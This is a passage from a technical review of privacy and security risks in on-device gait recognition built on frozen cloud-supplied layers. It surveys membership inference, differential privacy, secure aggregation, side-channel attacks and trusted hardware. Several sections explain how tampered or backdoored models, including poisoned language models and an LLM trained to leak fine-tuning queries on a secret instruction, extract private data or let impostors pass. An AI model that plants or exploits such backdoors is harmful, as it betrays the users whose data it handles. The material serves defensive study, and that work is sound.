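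For digits and objects, the phone's part of the network would have been a single linear layer, the case that Oz and colleagues found difficult. The attack worked about as well after one pass through the training data as after 512. It was weaker but still worked when the attacker had the wrong kind of data. A reconstruction network trained on CIFAR-100 pictures recovered CIFAR-10 pictures 17% of the time, with a 4% rate of chance matches.

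Maciazek and Allison didn't test a contrastive loss either, but nothing in their method depends on the loss. The cloud could use walks from its public datasets in place of the owner's, train millions of versions of the upper layers on them, and learn to recover walks from weights. It would first have to obtain the owner's upper layers, and its success would depend on the number of recordings they were trained on. In every test, going from 10 to 40 pictures cut the success rate to a fifth or less of its previous value. The gait example, with 20 recordings, falls between the two.

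### Checking whether a recording was used

A membership inference attack tests only whether a particular record was in the training data. Wu and Cao (2025) explain in *Membership Inference Attacks on Large-Scale Models* that this can be sensitive in itself, for example if it shows that someone's data belonged to an institution's records. They note that attacks using imitation models tend to work best, provided the attacker has data very similar to the original training data. A cloud provider with large public gait datasets would be well placed to attempt such an attack.

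In *Impact of Dataset Properties on Membership Inference Vulnerability of Deep Transfer Learning* (2024), Tobaben, Ito and colleagues measured this risk for a single layer trained on frozen features, using images and an attack called LiRA. The attacker trains imitation models, some with the record in question and some without it, and checks which group's losses on that record the real model's loss resembles more. The attacker needs only the real model's outputs, not its weights.

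The attacker's advantage is the rate of correct detections minus the rate of false alarms. It fell roughly in proportion to 1/√*S*, where *S* is the number of training examples in each category. Four times as many examples would therefore roughly halve the advantage.

To see why, suppose a classifier stores the average of its *S* training vectors for each category and scores a new vector by its similarity to that average. Including a vector in training shifts its own score by an amount proportional to 1/*S*. The score also varies by chance with the other examples in the training set, and this variation shrinks only in proportion to 1/√*S*. The shift is therefore about 1/√*S* times the size of the chance variation.

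Adding examples reduces the attack's success too slowly to protect small datasets. Tobaben and colleagues calculated how many examples per category would hold the attack to the success rate that differential privacy with an ε of 1 allows, assuming two categories. Protecting the average example to this level would take 19,000 per category with false alarms limited to one in a thousand. Protecting the most exposed example would take 7 million, even at a much looser false-alarm rate of one in ten.

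Freezing helps if the upper layers leave the phone, because fewer weights carry traces of the owner's data. Tobaben and colleagues' formula underestimated the leakage from networks trained from scratch, possibly because private data had shaped every weight, although the attack on those networks was also stronger. The earlier *Privacy Analysis of Deep Learning in the Wild* (2020) found that membership inference became much less accurate as more layers were frozen.

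For a single owner's gait system, the finished layers could also reveal who the owner is, which is a more basic concern than membership. The contrastive loss trains the layers to group the owner's recordings tightly and place them far from public walks. Someone with the layers and several recordings of a suspect could check whether the suspect's recordings are grouped and separated in the same way. If so, this would be evidence that the suspect owned the phone, even if none of those recordings had been used in training.

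### Training the upper layers with noise

The main defence for finished layers is to train them with differential privacy. In the usual method, the phone computes a separate gradient for each example at every training step and scales down any gradient longer than a fixed limit, so that no single example has too much influence. It then sums the gradients, adds random noise in proportion to the limit, and updates the weights with the result.

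Only the upper layers need added noise, because the frozen ones contain no private data. The phone must add noise to every weight it trains, and the total noise grows with the square root of the number of those weights, so the noise does less damage when fewer weights are trained. Freezing three of LeNet4's layers cuts the number of trained weights by more than half, which makes the total noise about a third smaller.

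With very little training data, adding enough noise to block the attack still lowers accuracy substantially. Maciazek and Allison looked for the least noise that would reduce their attack's success rate to 1.5%, just above the 1% expected by chance. With 10 training pictures, this noise lowered accuracy by more than 30 percentage points on both digits and CIFAR-10. With 40, accuracy fell by slightly more than 10 points. The formal guarantee was still weak. For CIFAR-10 with 10 pictures, ε was 15.5, which allows one changed picture to make a result about 5 million times as likely.

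Large datasets are much easier to protect. Tobaben and colleagues say that private training often has a negligible effect on accuracy when there are tens of thousands of examples per category and a good pre-trained base. The noise has to hide one example, so its size stays the same however many others there are. The defence therefore reduces accuracy far less when a company trains shared layers on data from many users than when one phone learns from 20 recordings.

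Even if the accuracy were acceptable, the usual differential privacy guarantee would not protect the walk of the gait system's owner, which is what the owner most needs to hide. The guarantee limits the influence of one recording, but all 20 of the owner's recordings show the same walk. An ε of 1 per recording becomes 20 for the whole set, which allows the probability of a given training result to change by a factor of nearly 500 million. A low ε for the whole set would make the layers almost independent of the owner's walk, so they couldn't recognise it.

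Noise can also protect the gradients sent during joint training, if the phone adds it before the upload. In the experiments by Badiya and colleagues, limiting gradient size without adding noise hardly helped, leaving structural similarity at 0.77. A little noise reduced it to 0.31 and ten times as much to 0.03, but stronger noise also made the shared model less accurate.

Chen and colleagues found the same conflict for text. At the lowest noise level they tried, the attack still recovered about 100% of the text. Noise levels high enough to reduce recovery below 2% made the model unusable. In their description, the server adds this noise to the combined updates, so it would not protect clients from the server. With the smallest 90% of the gradient values deleted, the attack still recovered 60 to 65% of the text.

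### Hiding each update in a total

Secure aggregation protects joint training without adding noise to the result. Each pair of phones shares a secret random number. One phone adds it to its update, and the other subtracts it from its own. Suppose phones A, B and C have updates of 0.2, 0.5 and −0.1, and the secret numbers are 7 for A and B, 3 for A and C, and 5 for B and C.

| Phone | What it sends |
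|---|---|
| A | 0.2 + 7 + 3 = 10.2 |
| B | 0.5 − 7 + 5 = −1.5 |
| C | −0.1 − 3 − 5 = −8.1 |
| Total | 0.6 |

The secret numbers cancel, so the server gets the correct total of 0.6. If the numbers are drawn from a large enough range, the server learns nothing beyond that total from the individual messages.

The total can still leak pictures, as Badiya and colleagues found when they tested their attack on the combined update from four clients. With one picture per client, the reconstructions had a structural similarity of 0.59, close to the 0.63 for a single client with a batch of four. With four pictures per client it was 0.25, almost matching a single client with a batch of 16. In these tests, secure aggregation protected the pictures about as well as a larger batch would. The total did not show which client had supplied each picture, but a face or a distinctive walk might still identify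 its owner.

Adding up many more updates should therefore help, and it also lets each phone add less noise. Because the server sees only the total, each phone can add a small share of the noise needed to protect that total. Independent random errors partly cancel, so with 1,000 phones each one needs to add about 1/32 of the final noise level.

Secure aggregation suits layers that all users share. A phone could help train a common layer that describes walks in general and keep a small final layer for recognising its owner. Adding that final layer into a total would lose the information that makes it useful. Secure aggregation doesn't help with backups either, because a new phone needs its owner's exact weights, so backups have to rely on encryption.

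## What if the cloud supplies tampered layers?

Wang and colleagues assume that the cloud follows the protocol, so they do not consider what it could gain by altering the layers it sends. Other researchers have shown that altered layers can make a network record its training data or leak more about it. But each of these attacks works only if the victim returns trained weights, gradients or answers to queries. If the phone returns nothing that depends on its owner's walks, the cloud can't use tampered layers to learn about them. The cloud might still use tampered layers to make the gait system accept an impostor, and freezing the layers would help such an attack survive.

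### Weights that record their training data

*Privacy Backdoors* (Feng and Tramèr, 2024) describes an attack on people who download a trained model and continue training it on private data. The attacker edits some weights in advance so that certain neurons stay inactive for almost every input. When a training example activates one of these neurons, the update changes its weights by a multiple of that example and switches the neuron off. Later examples then can't overwrite the stored example, even over thousands of training steps.

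Suppose one of these neurons receives the activations from the accelerometer example, (2, 0, 4, 5). Its weights change from (1, 1, 1, 1) to (0.8, 1, 0.6, 0.5), and its bias falls by 0.1. The attacker subtracts the old weights from the new ones to get (−0.2, 0, −0.4, −0.5), then divides by −0.1 to recover (2, 0, 4, 5). Ordinary gradient inversion uses the same division, but here the attacker needs only the finished weights.

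Feng and Tramèr recovered dozens of training examples from an image model and a language model. The pictures were grey but recognisable, and some of the recovered questions matched the originals almost word for word. However, the tampered image model was only 82.6% accurate on a set of pictures in 101 categories, compared with 95.0% for an untouched one. Feng and Tramèr suggest that an attacker could make up for the lost accuracy by tampering with a larger model.

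The attack assumes that the victim trains the whole model. If the phone freezes the altered layers, training doesn't change their weights, so they can't record anything.

### How frozen layers can still expose training data

Feng and Tramèr's second attack targets networks whose lower layers stay frozen. These layers determine what the trainable layers above them receive. Feng and Tramèr designed them so that one output is zero for every input except one record the attacker chooses. The gradient for an upper-layer weight is proportional to the number it multiplies, so the weights attached to this output change only if the chosen record is in the training data. The attacker queries the model with that record before and after training and checks whether the answer has changed.

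This reveals only whether the victim used the record, and the attacker must already have a copy of it. Against the gait system, the attacker would also need to be able to query the finished system.

A separate paper with the same main title, *Privacy Backdoors* (Wen, Marchyok and colleagues, 2024), uses a simpler method. For image models, the attacker trains the base model to do badly on a set of target records before releasing it. If the victim then trains on some of those records, the model improves on them much more than on the other targets, and the difference is visible in its answers.

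The test closest to feature transfer used a frozen image encoder and trained only the final classification layer on ImageNet pictures. With false alarms limited to 1%, the attacker identified 2.4% of the target pictures that were in the training data when the encoder was clean, and 32.4% when it was poisoned. The victim's accuracy fell from 71.1% to 68.2%, a loss that would be hard to notice without a clean model for comparison.

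For language models, Wen and colleagues did the opposite and made the base model memorise the targets. The share of targets that the attacker detected rose from 2.0% to 32.6% when the victim trained only LoRA modules. In another test, where the victim trained the whole model, tampering also exposed records that the attacker had not targeted. The attacker detected about 66% of these, compared with 87% of the targets and 5% without tampering.

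### Frozen layers combined with prepared trainable ones

A server can recover much more if it also supplies some of the trainable layers and receives their gradients. *MineGrad* (Sami, Sen and Güler, 2026) studies federated learning in which 100 users download a frozen transformer, along with LoRA modules and a classification layer that they train.

The malicious server alters the frozen layers so that they preserve the vector for each piece of text and mark it strongly with its position. It sets the trainable parts so that one position dominates each column of the gradient. It knows the other factors in that column, so it can divide them out and recover the text at that position.

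In the main tests, each text was 16 tokens (words or parts of words) long. Sami and colleagues measured how closely the recovered texts matched the originals using ROUGE-L, which gives 1 for a perfect match. The score was 1.0 on all five datasets for three of the four language models, and between 0.91 and 0.94 for the fourth.

Training fewer weights did not prevent the attack. LoRA modules of rank 4 revealed four tokens in each block, so the server used four blocks to recover all 16 tokens. Larger batches gave more protection. The server recovered at least 97.8% of the tokens from batches of 8 texts, but only 42 to 52% from batches of 64.

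MineGrad also recovered small pictures, with an average LPIPS distance of about 0.2 from the originals. The server doesn't need to search a fixed vocabulary to recover a single text or picture, so the same principle could apply to a spectrogram. For a batch of texts, though, it recovers averages of several tokens and has to search the vocabulary to separate them, which it couldn't do with walks.

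Sami and colleagues do not try to keep the model accurate. They argue that federated learning usually runs in the background, often overnight, and that the server needs only one round. By the time a user notices that the model works badly, the server may already have the data.

A more recent attack, NeuroImprint, avoids this weakness. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe it in *From Efficiency to Leakage Privacy Backdoor in Federated Language Model Fine-Tuning*. It corrupts only a trainable adapter and leaves the frozen base model unchanged. It tries to give each training example its own neuron, which changes only once, because the usual optimisers for language models carry over information from earlier steps and would otherwise mix the examples together. The next layer cancels the adapter's effect on the output, so the model works normally.

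NeuroImprint reconstructed 59 to 79% of the training examples across four language models and four datasets. Shi and colleagues assumed secure aggregation, so the server saw only the sum of the users' updates. But the server needed public data similar to the private data to prepare the adapter.

Each phone in the gait system designs its own upper layers, so the cloud could prepare those layers for these two attacks only if the phones switched to joint training. Even if the phones then supplied the shared upper layers themselves, the cloud could still benefit from tampering with the frozen layers φ. It could choose a φ that preserves the spectrogram exactly, which would make any feature vector it recovered from a gradient easy to invert.

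### Every privacy attack needs a return path

| Attack | What the attacker prepares | What the attacker needs back | What the attacker learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and Tramèr, recording neurons | Weights that the victim continues to train | Finished weights or, for simple networks, answers to queries | Whole training examples |
| Feng and Tramèr, frozen layers | An output that responds to one record | Finished weights or answers to queries | Whether the victim used that record |
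| Wen and colleagues | A poisoned base model, frozen or trainable | Answers to queries | Whether the victim used a given record |
| Sami and colleagues | A frozen base and trainable modules | Gradients | Text and pictures |
| Shi and colleagues | A trainable adapter | Summed updates | Text |

Query access can also be enough to recover text. *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs* (2025) describes a base model that its supplier has trained to repeat training queries when given a secret instruction. If a developer fine-tunes this model on private queries and offers it to the public, the supplier can use the instruction to extract those queries.

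If a phone sends nothing that depends on its owner's walks, none of these return paths exist, so the earlier proof covers tampered layers too. Even if a tampered network stored a perfect copy of every walk, the copy would stay on the phone.

Tampering makes any exception to the rule more serious, because a malicious cloud can design the layers to exploit it. If a phone uploaded its upper layers in an unencrypted backup, for example, an honest-but-curious cloud would have only the traces that ordinary training left in them, while a malicious cloud could have chosen φ to make those traces clearer.

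The cloud could also make the timing of downloads reveal more. In the earlier example, 60% of injured owners' phones sent a request, and a request put the estimated probability of an injury at about 20%. Suppose the cloud altered φ to scramble the features of anyone with a limp. If every injured owner's phone then rejected its owner and sent a request, the estimate would rise to about 29%. Similarly, layers that made the app crash on certain walks could make crash reports reveal how the owner walks. Both attacks are hypothetical, and a fixed download schedule would prevent the first.

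### Making an impostor look like the owner

The phone's upper layers, *g*, can only distinguish walks that φ maps to different feature vectors. If φ maps an impostor's walk and the owner's walk to the same vector, *g* gives both the same output, however it is trained on the phone. The distance between the outputs is then zero, which is below the acceptance threshold of 0.75, so the phone accepts the impostor.

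Tampering that made φ produce the same features for everyone's walk would be easy to detect. The loss for every stranger pair would stay at 1.5², or 2.25, so the phone could detect that training had failed. An attacker would do better to tamper only with the features φ produces for one impostor and leave that person out of the public samples.

Yao, Li and colleagues (2019) developed an attack of this kind for transfer learning, called a latent backdoor, in *Regula Sub-rosa*. The attacker chooses a target person and a trigger, such as a mark on the face, then alters the base model so that any face with the trigger produces features like the target's. The target isn't among the people the released model recognises, so tests of its outputs can't find the backdoor. When a company later adapts the model to recognise a group that includes the target, the company's own training activates the backdoor.

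Yao and colleagues demonstrated the attack on face, iris and traffic sign recognition. They placed the backdoor in layers that would stay frozen, and noted that an attacker who supplies the model can recommend which layers to freeze. In feature transfer, the cloud operator would already know which layers are frozen, because the cloud and the phone agree on them beforehand.

Freezing therefore stops altered layers from recording private data but preserves any backdoor they contain. The survey *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) reports that training the entire model on new data virtually eliminated one such backdoor. *Backdoor Attacks against Transfer Learning with Pre-trained Deep Learning Models* (2020) explains that if altered frozen layers can imitate a target's features, further training on local data won't prevent the resulting error. That paper covers systems for bioelectric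 signals as well as images, so it is more relevant to motion sensors than work on faces alone.

Some attacks need no trigger. In *Facial Misrecognition Systems*, Zehavi, Nitzan and Shamir (2023) edited the last layer of a Siamese face-recognition network, which has the same basic design as the gait system. The edited network judged pictures of Morgan Freeman and Scarlett Johansson to show the same person 98.47% of the time. They could also stop the network from matching different pictures of a chosen person, with success rates of 97 to 98% for ten celebrities. Accuracy for everyone else barely changed, in most cases falling by less than 0.05%.

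These results don't transfer directly to the gait system. Zehavi and colleagues edited the last layer, which in feature transfer belongs to the phone. Both their method and the latent backdoor need samples from the target, and the cloud has no samples of the owner's walk unless it gets them elsewhere, such as from another app on the phone. *A Master Key Backdoor for Universal Impersonation Attack against DNN-based Face Verification* (2021) describes a backdoor meant to let one attacker pass as any enrolled person, which would remove the need to choose a target. But this backdoor is in the network that compares the faces, and the phone trains that part of the gait system.

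It may be easier to attack the system through the feature vectors of strangers. The phone has no evidence that they came from real walks, or that the cloud used φ to compute them. If the cloud sent vectors with an obvious artificial pattern, the upper layers could learn to reject that pattern instead of learning what distinguishes the owner. The system would do well in training and in any test that used more of the cloud's vectors, but it might then accept almost anyone who picked up the phone. Wang and colleagues don't discuss this possibility.

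In any of these cases, the cloud would gain from an acceptance only if an accomplice were holding the phone. But if gait recognition protects the phone's contents, that accomplice could read all kinds of private data, including data the gait system never used.

### Checking what the cloud sends

Wen and colleagues recommend that model makers publish checksums, or hashes, and that users insist on them. A hash is a short string computed from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. A digital signature also shows who approved the file. These checks catch a third party who modifies a well-known model and uploads it again, perhaps claiming to have improved it, but not a dishonest maker, whose tampered file will have a valid hash and signature.

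Publishing a hash still limits what a dishonest cloud provider can do. If every phone checks its download against the same public hash, the provider can't send different layers to one person, and outside researchers can examine the exact file that everyone uses. The hash should cover the strangers' feature vectors as well as the layers.

Examining the file may not show whether the layers were tampered with, because nobody can reliably tell what a large network does from its weights. Many backdoor detectors look for a trigger, so they miss Zehavi and colleagues' attack, which has none. Zehavi and colleagues found a way to detect their own edits, but then designed a version of the attack that evades it.

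Another option is to get the layers from an independent source, such as the phone's manufacturer. This shifts trust to another company, which helps if that company has less reason to cheat or more to lose. The phone can also choose random starting weights for its upper layers, as it does in the gait system. This blocks attacks that depend on prepared adapters or classification layers, but it doesn't remove a backdoor from φ.

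For joint training, Wei (2026), in *TriShield*, proposes a defence against NeuroImprint that runs on the user's device. It has three parts:

1. Before training, the device looks for suspicious neurons in the adapter, such as near-duplicates, and resets them to random values.
2. It runs a few practice steps on public data without changing the weights. These fill the optimiser's memory with information that the server doesn't have, so the server can't easily work backwards from the update.
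3. After training, it keeps only the parts of the update that point in directions useful for similar public data.

In tests on GPT-2, the attacker recovered no private text, whether the user had 8 training examples or 1,024. Wei also tried five variants of the attack, two of which got past the inspection. One of those two recovered nothing even without a defence. Only the filtering in the third step stopped the other. In a smaller test with a looser filter, half of that variant's recording neurons still leaked.

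The evidence that TriShield preserves accuracy is weak. Wei measured accuracy on 15 private examples, and it fell from 53.3% to 46.7%, a difference of one example. The paper's claim of less than 0.3% accuracy loss on large datasets is a projection. Its proof that the filter removes all private information assumes that the recorded data lies entirely outside the directions the filter keeps. An attacker who knows about the defence would try to violate that assumption.

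Differentially private training limits leakage even from tampered models. But in Feng and Tramèr's tests, leakage reached roughly 70% of the theoretical maximum ε, so users shouldn't assume that a loose limit greatly overstates the actual leakage.

Against backdoors in φ, the phone's best defence may be to stop freezing it. Yao and colleagues tried four defences, and only training more of the layers disrupted their backdoor, though this may reduce accuracy. Unfreezing would let altered neurons record the owner's walks again, but this threatens privacy only if the trained weights or something computed from them leaves the phone. A phone with no private uplink can therefore unfreeze φ without revealing anything to the cloud, though training will be slower. If the network is as small as LeNet4, the phone could even discard the supplied layers and train from scratch, which the earlier timings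 suggest would take less than half an hour.

A phone that trained from scratch would still depend on the cloud for examples of strangers. It could request the strangers' spectrograms instead of their feature vectors and compute the features itself using φ. The cloud could still send fake spectrograms, so the developer should also test the finished system on real people whose walking data did not come from the cloud.

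## What can still leak from the device itself?

Even if the phone sends nothing private to the cloud, it still holds the owner's recordings, the feature vectors computed from them and the layers trained on them. The walking signal is the easiest to steal, because other apps can often read the accelerometer. An attacker has to break into the app's storage to get the saved feature vectors. Measuring the chip's power use or emissions usually takes laboratory equipment and physical access. Public frozen layers help an attacker who has copied the feature vectors or measured the chip, but they don't make the accelerometer easier to read.

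### Other apps can read the motion sensors

Wang and colleagues tested two ways to fool the gait system. In one, somebody who has found the phone tries other people's walks. The test used 1,684 spectrograms from a dataset of 744 people the system had not seen. The system accepted them 0.05% of the time for owners from the McGill dataset, 0.35% for owners from ZJU and 2.4% for owners from IDNet. Comparing each walk with 32 stored recordings reduced the highest rate to about 1%.

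In the other, the attacker tricks the owner into installing an app that records the accelerometer, then programs a robot to reproduce the owner's walk. Wang and colleagues assumed that the robot could do this perfectly. Without any defence, the attack succeeded 80 to 100% of the time.

The usual defence is to add random noise to the readings that other apps receive, while giving the gait system clean ones. Even with noise as strong as the signal, the attack worked about half the time on average, and every time against some owners. Small irregularities in the input tend not to affect a neural network's output, so much of the noise had little effect on this one. An attacker could also filter some of the noise out.

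Wang and colleagues therefore trained the network to treat the noise as a sign of stolen data. The phone adds noise to copies of its owner's walking recordings, pairs them with clean recordings and labels each pair as a mismatch, so the contrastive loss pushes the two apart. For owners in the McGill and IDNet datasets, this reduced the attack's success rate to below 10%. When the attacker filtered out the noise, the rate rose to about 20%. Training on filtered copies as well stopped the attack, but it requires guessing which filter the attacker will use.

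Random noise gave device owners in the ZJU dataset little extra protection, because the network filtered it out of the slower body-sensor signal. A weak sine wave at about the frequency of the walk protected them much better, reducing the attack's success rates to near zero for most of the 136 people. Noise also makes legitimate apps less accurate. With noise added, a step counter had errors of 7 to 13% in the other two datasets, and its error almost doubled for ZJU.

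This defence protects the phone's lock but doesn't keep the owner's walk private. The malicious app still gets a recording close to the real one, and could upload it to identify them or look for a limp. A clean recording from another device, such as a fitness band, wouldn't carry the signature. The phone's manufacturer would have to build the defence into the sensor interface, since an ordinary app can't change what other apps receive.

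Wang and colleagues' statement that any app can read these sensors was already slightly too broad in 2020. Since Android 9, released in 2018, an app in the background gets no accelerometer readings unless it runs a foreground service, which normally shows a notification. Android 12 added a limit of 200 readings a second for apps that don't declare a special permission, which Android grants automatically. The limit does little to prevent an app from recording a walk, which has only about two steps a second. On iPhones, an open app can read the raw accelerometer without a permission prompt, although it needs the user's permission to read step counts or activity history. These rules make secret recording harder, but a game or fitness app that the owner leaves running can still record a walk.

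### Saved feature vectors need the same protection as recordings

The gait system has to store some data about the phone's owner, because it compares each new walk with earlier ones. Storing the frozen layers' output as well would speed up training, because the phone normally recomputes that output for each recording in every epoch, even though it never changes.

In *Cache and Reuse*, Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2024) trained only the last five blocks of the image classifier MobileNetV2 and found that the pass through the frozen layers took 53% of the computation and 79% of the memory traffic. To avoid repeating that pass, they proposed running each example through the frozen layers once and caching the output. On a small Nvidia computer, this made training 6.6 times faster when only the last block was trainable.

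Training on images often shifts or flips them at random in each epoch, so outputs saved from an earlier epoch would no longer match. Yang and colleagues apply these changes to the saved feature vectors instead. They also compress the vectors, because the uncompressed cache for CIFAR-100 would take up 3.6 gigabytes, compared with 664 megabytes for the images. Storing each number in two bits reduced the cache to 226 megabytes. Accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 76.3% with or without the compressed cache when the last four blocks were trainable.

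A cache for the gait system would be tiny, since 20 recordings would take up about 50 kilobytes after three frozen layers. The strangers' feature vectors that the cloud sends are already a cache of this kind, so a developer might naturally save the owner's vectors alongside them.

The developer might mistake the owner's cached vectors for harmless temporary files. Anyone who installs the app has the frozen layers, so someone who copied the cache could do everything that a cloud could do with uploaded activations. Compressing the vectors might blur a reconstruction, but an attacker can still recognise the owner from them if the gait system can.

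The phone should therefore encrypt the cache, leave it out of unencrypted backups and delete it whenever the owner deletes the recordings. It should also delete the old vectors when the cloud releases new frozen layers, because the old vectors would be useless for further training, but an attacker who had kept the old layers could still invert them. For everyday comparisons, the phone could store the network's final output for each walk, which is only 128 numbers and still describes the owner, but probably in less detail.

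Android and iOS normally stop apps from reading each other's private files, so an attacker would need a security flaw, full control of the phone or an exposed backup. Encryption doesn't protect the vectors during training, because the phone has to decrypt them in memory first. A review of AI on phones by Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), also titled *SoK*, lists private data in memory among the things an attacker may recover by observing a running model.

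### Reading the input from a chip's emissions

A chip's power use, electromagnetic emissions and timing vary slightly with the numbers it processes. An attacker who measures these variations may be able to work out the numbers without access to the memory. This is called a side-channel attack.

*CSI Neural Network* (Batina, Bhasin and colleagues, 2018) describes an attack that recovered a network's input from a single measurement of the electromagnetic emissions of a microcontroller, a small, simple processor found in household devices. The attacker must know the weights of the first layer, which multiplies each input number by many weights, one after another. The strength of the emissions depends on how many 1s each result contains in binary, so the attacker can predict the pattern for every possible input and choose the input whose predicted pattern best matches the measurement.

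Suppose the known weights are 1, 3, 5 and 7, and the input is either 3 or 4.

| Weight | Result for input 3 | Number of 1s | Result for input 4 | Number of 1s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 (binary 11) | 2 | 4 (binary 100) | 1 |
| 3 | 9 (binary 1001) | 2 | 12 (binary 1100) | 2 |
| 5 | 15 (binary 1111) | 4 | 20 (binary 10100) | 2 |
| 7 | 21 (binary 10101) | 3 | 28 (binary 11100) | 3 |

If the strength of the emissions follows the pattern 2, 2, 4, 3, the input was 3. Real measurements are noisy, and Batina and colleagues needed at least 20 multiplications to recover an input reliably. They tested fully connected networks, but a convolutional layer also multiplies each input many times. LeNet4's first layer has 32 filters of 25 weights each, so it multiplies most numbers in the spectrogram 800 times.

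In feature transfer, the attacker already has the weights because the frozen layers are public. If the phone trained its own first layer, the attacker would first have to recover that layer's weights. Batina and colleagues also recovered weights, but they needed about 1,000 measurements with known inputs.

Training on the phone could also make the attack easier. Batina and colleagues had only one measurement for each input because a network in use normally receives a new input each time. During training, the phone runs the same recordings through the frozen layers in every epoch, so an attacker could measure each one many times. A cache would reduce this to one pass, which would lower the side-channel risk but leave more private data in storage.

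In *Leaky Nets*, Maji, Banerjee and Chandrakasan (2021) used timing instead. On an 8-bit microcontroller, the time to multiply two numbers depends on their digits, and the time to convert a whole number to decimal form reveals its approximate size. They recovered photographs exactly from these times. They didn't need to know the weights beforehand, because they could work them out by timing the device on inputs they chose. An attacker could skip that step for first layers that are public.

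The method was much harder to use on two other processors, whose timings varied less. Maji and colleagues also rewrote the arithmetic to always take the same time, but the chip's power use still revealed information about the weights. Batina and colleagues suggest doing the multiplications in random order or mixing the data with random numbers, but both slow the device down.

Phones are harder to attack than microcontrollers because their processors do many calculations at once and other parts of the chip add noise to the measurements. Some recent attacks still work on parallel hardware. In *Kraken*, Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) extracted weights from the graphics processor of a small Nvidia computer by modelling the combined power use of 32 calculations running together. They also detected leakage from a desktop graphics card a metre away, through glass. Their attacks recover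 weights and assume that the attacker knows the inputs, so in feature transfer they would threaten the private upper layers more directly than the recordings.

Attackers don't always need a probe. *ML-Assisted Power Side-Channel Attacks on ML Accelerators in Shared FPGAs* (2026) describes how to reconstruct colour pictures from voltage changes measured on the chip itself, in this case an FPGA, which users can rewire for different tasks and sometimes share. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (2026), a survey, cites several earlier attacks that recovered inputs from FPGAs. *Power Side-Channel Membership Inference Attack on Embedded Machine Learning* (2026) instead uses power measurements to infer whether a particular example was in a model's training data. *Detokenization Leaks* (2026) reconstructs a local language model's output from activity in the processor's cache, a small, fast memory that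 programs share.

The published attacks on hardware closest to phones reveal less about the owner, and none would reveal how the owner walks. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (2026), a review, describes attacks that used cache timing on small devices to find a network's structure and the dimensions of its input pictures. Another attack used timings on mobile graphics processors to find a network's structure.

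According to *Sustainability Is Not Linear* (2026), Android also blocks ordinary apps from many low-level electrical readings, partly to prevent side-channel attacks, although apps can still get less precise battery data. An attacker who wants to know how someone walks would therefore find it far easier to read the accelerometer than to measure the chip's power use.

### Hiding part of the network in secure hardware

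A trusted execution environment (TEE) hides its memory even from the phone's operating system, but running a whole network inside one can be up to 50 times slower than running it on a graphics processor. So researchers have tried to run only the most sensitive parts inside the TEE and the rest outside.

*TEESlice* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) showed that these partitions often fail to protect the model. Companies usually start from a public pre-trained network, which an attacker can also download. The attacker combines it with the weights exposed outside the TEE, then trains the result to imitate the protected model. Li and colleagues tested this attack on five types of partition. The copies were 3.85 to 4.56 times as accurate as those made when the TEE hid the entire model. With no protection, the figure was 4.57, so some partitions gave almost no protection.

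This happened because companies trained the whole network on private data before deciding which parts to hide. Training had already changed weights throughout the network, including those outside the hidden parts.

TEESlice divides the network before private training begins. It leaves a public network (the backbone) unchanged and adds small private layers (slices) between its layers. Only the slices learn from private data, and they run inside the TEE. To keep the private part small, TEESlice starts with many slices and repeatedly removes the least important ones, as long as accuracy stays within about 1% of the original model's.

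The table shows how much of the computation had to run inside the TEE to match the protection of hiding the entire model. The figures are averages over five networks and four image datasets. The fifth type of partition is not in the table because its share of computation inside the TEE can't be adjusted.

| What the TEE protects | Against copying the model | Against membership inference |
|---|---|---|
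| The last layers | 83% | 21% |
| The first layers | 94% | 71% |
| The largest weights | 82% | 53% |
| Layers in the middle | 97% | 46% |
| TEESlice's private slices | 3.4% | 3.4% |

TEESlice and feature transfer can both leave their public layers exposed because those layers were not trained on private data. The activations that pass through them still need protection.

TEESlice uses random masks to protect the values that the trusted execution environment (TEE) sends to the graphics processor. For example, applying the filter (1, 1) to the accelerometer readings (3, 1, 4) should give 4 and 5. The TEE adds a secret mask, (50, 20, 70), to the readings and sends the graphics processor (53, 21, 74). The graphics processor applies the filter and returns 74 and 95. The TEE has already computed the filter's output for the mask alone, 70 and 90, so it subtracts these and gets 4 and 5. In the real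 system, the numbers wrap round at a large prime, like hours on a clock, so every masked value is equally likely whatever the original reading was.

The subtraction works because a filter only multiplies and adds. Steps such as setting negative numbers to zero must stay inside the TEE, but they are a small part of the computation. TEESlice can also check the graphics processor's results with a quick randomised test, in case an attacker has altered them.

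Each mask must be random and used only once. Preparing one takes about as much computation as running the layer, so designers are tempted to store a few masks and combine them in different ways. Suppose every mask is a multiple of (1, 2). The TEE would then send *h*₁ + *c* and *h*₂ + 2*c*, where *c* is secret. Doubling the first number and subtracting the second cancels the mask and leaves 2*h*₁ − *h*₂. Saini, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise*, exploited this weakness in larger systems. They recovered the secrets protecting one layer of an eight-billion-parameter Llama model in about six minutes. *Amulet* (2025) avoids the problem by generating new masks for every input, which it can do in advance because the masks don't depend on the input.

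TEESlice is mainly meant to protect a company's model from the person using the device. Li and colleagues point out that this person controls the inputs anyway, so the design doesn't need to hide them. The gait system is instead meant to protect the phone's owner. The masks would keep the owner's features from malicious software that watches the graphics processor. But that software could still read the accelerometer signal before it reached the TEE, unless the phone had a secure connection from the sensor.

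Some systems for cloud servers try to protect the input by running the first layers inside a TEE. They send the later activations out unmasked, assuming that nobody can invert them. DRAG reconstructed inputs from the last layers of large image encoders, so this assumption is unsafe.

TEESlice also covers only the use of a finished model, while the gait system trains on the phone. To protect that training, the TEE would have to hold the owner's recordings, the gradients and the changing weights. This might be practical for a network as small as LeNet4, whose weights are less than a megabyte. Wang and colleagues trained it on the phone's ordinary processor, so moving the training into a TEE wouldn't mean giving up a graphics processor. But phone manufacturers usually decide which programs can run in the TEE, so an app developer might need their cooperation.

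Even then, someone with a probe might recover the owner's data by measuring the TEE's power use. Masks would hide the data from anyone measuring the graphics processor, but the TEE has to work with the unmasked numbers. Li and colleagues assume that the TEE is secure and do not test side-channel attacks.

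## Whose data do the downloaded layers and features expose?

The phone also holds data about strangers, because the cloud sends it feature vectors computed from their walks. Wang and colleagues accept that other users might recover some of this data, but they consider it harmless because it is public and has little business value. That reasoning holds for recordings anyone can download, but not for those that researchers can get only by signing an agreement, and it would be plainly wrong if a company used its own customers' walks.

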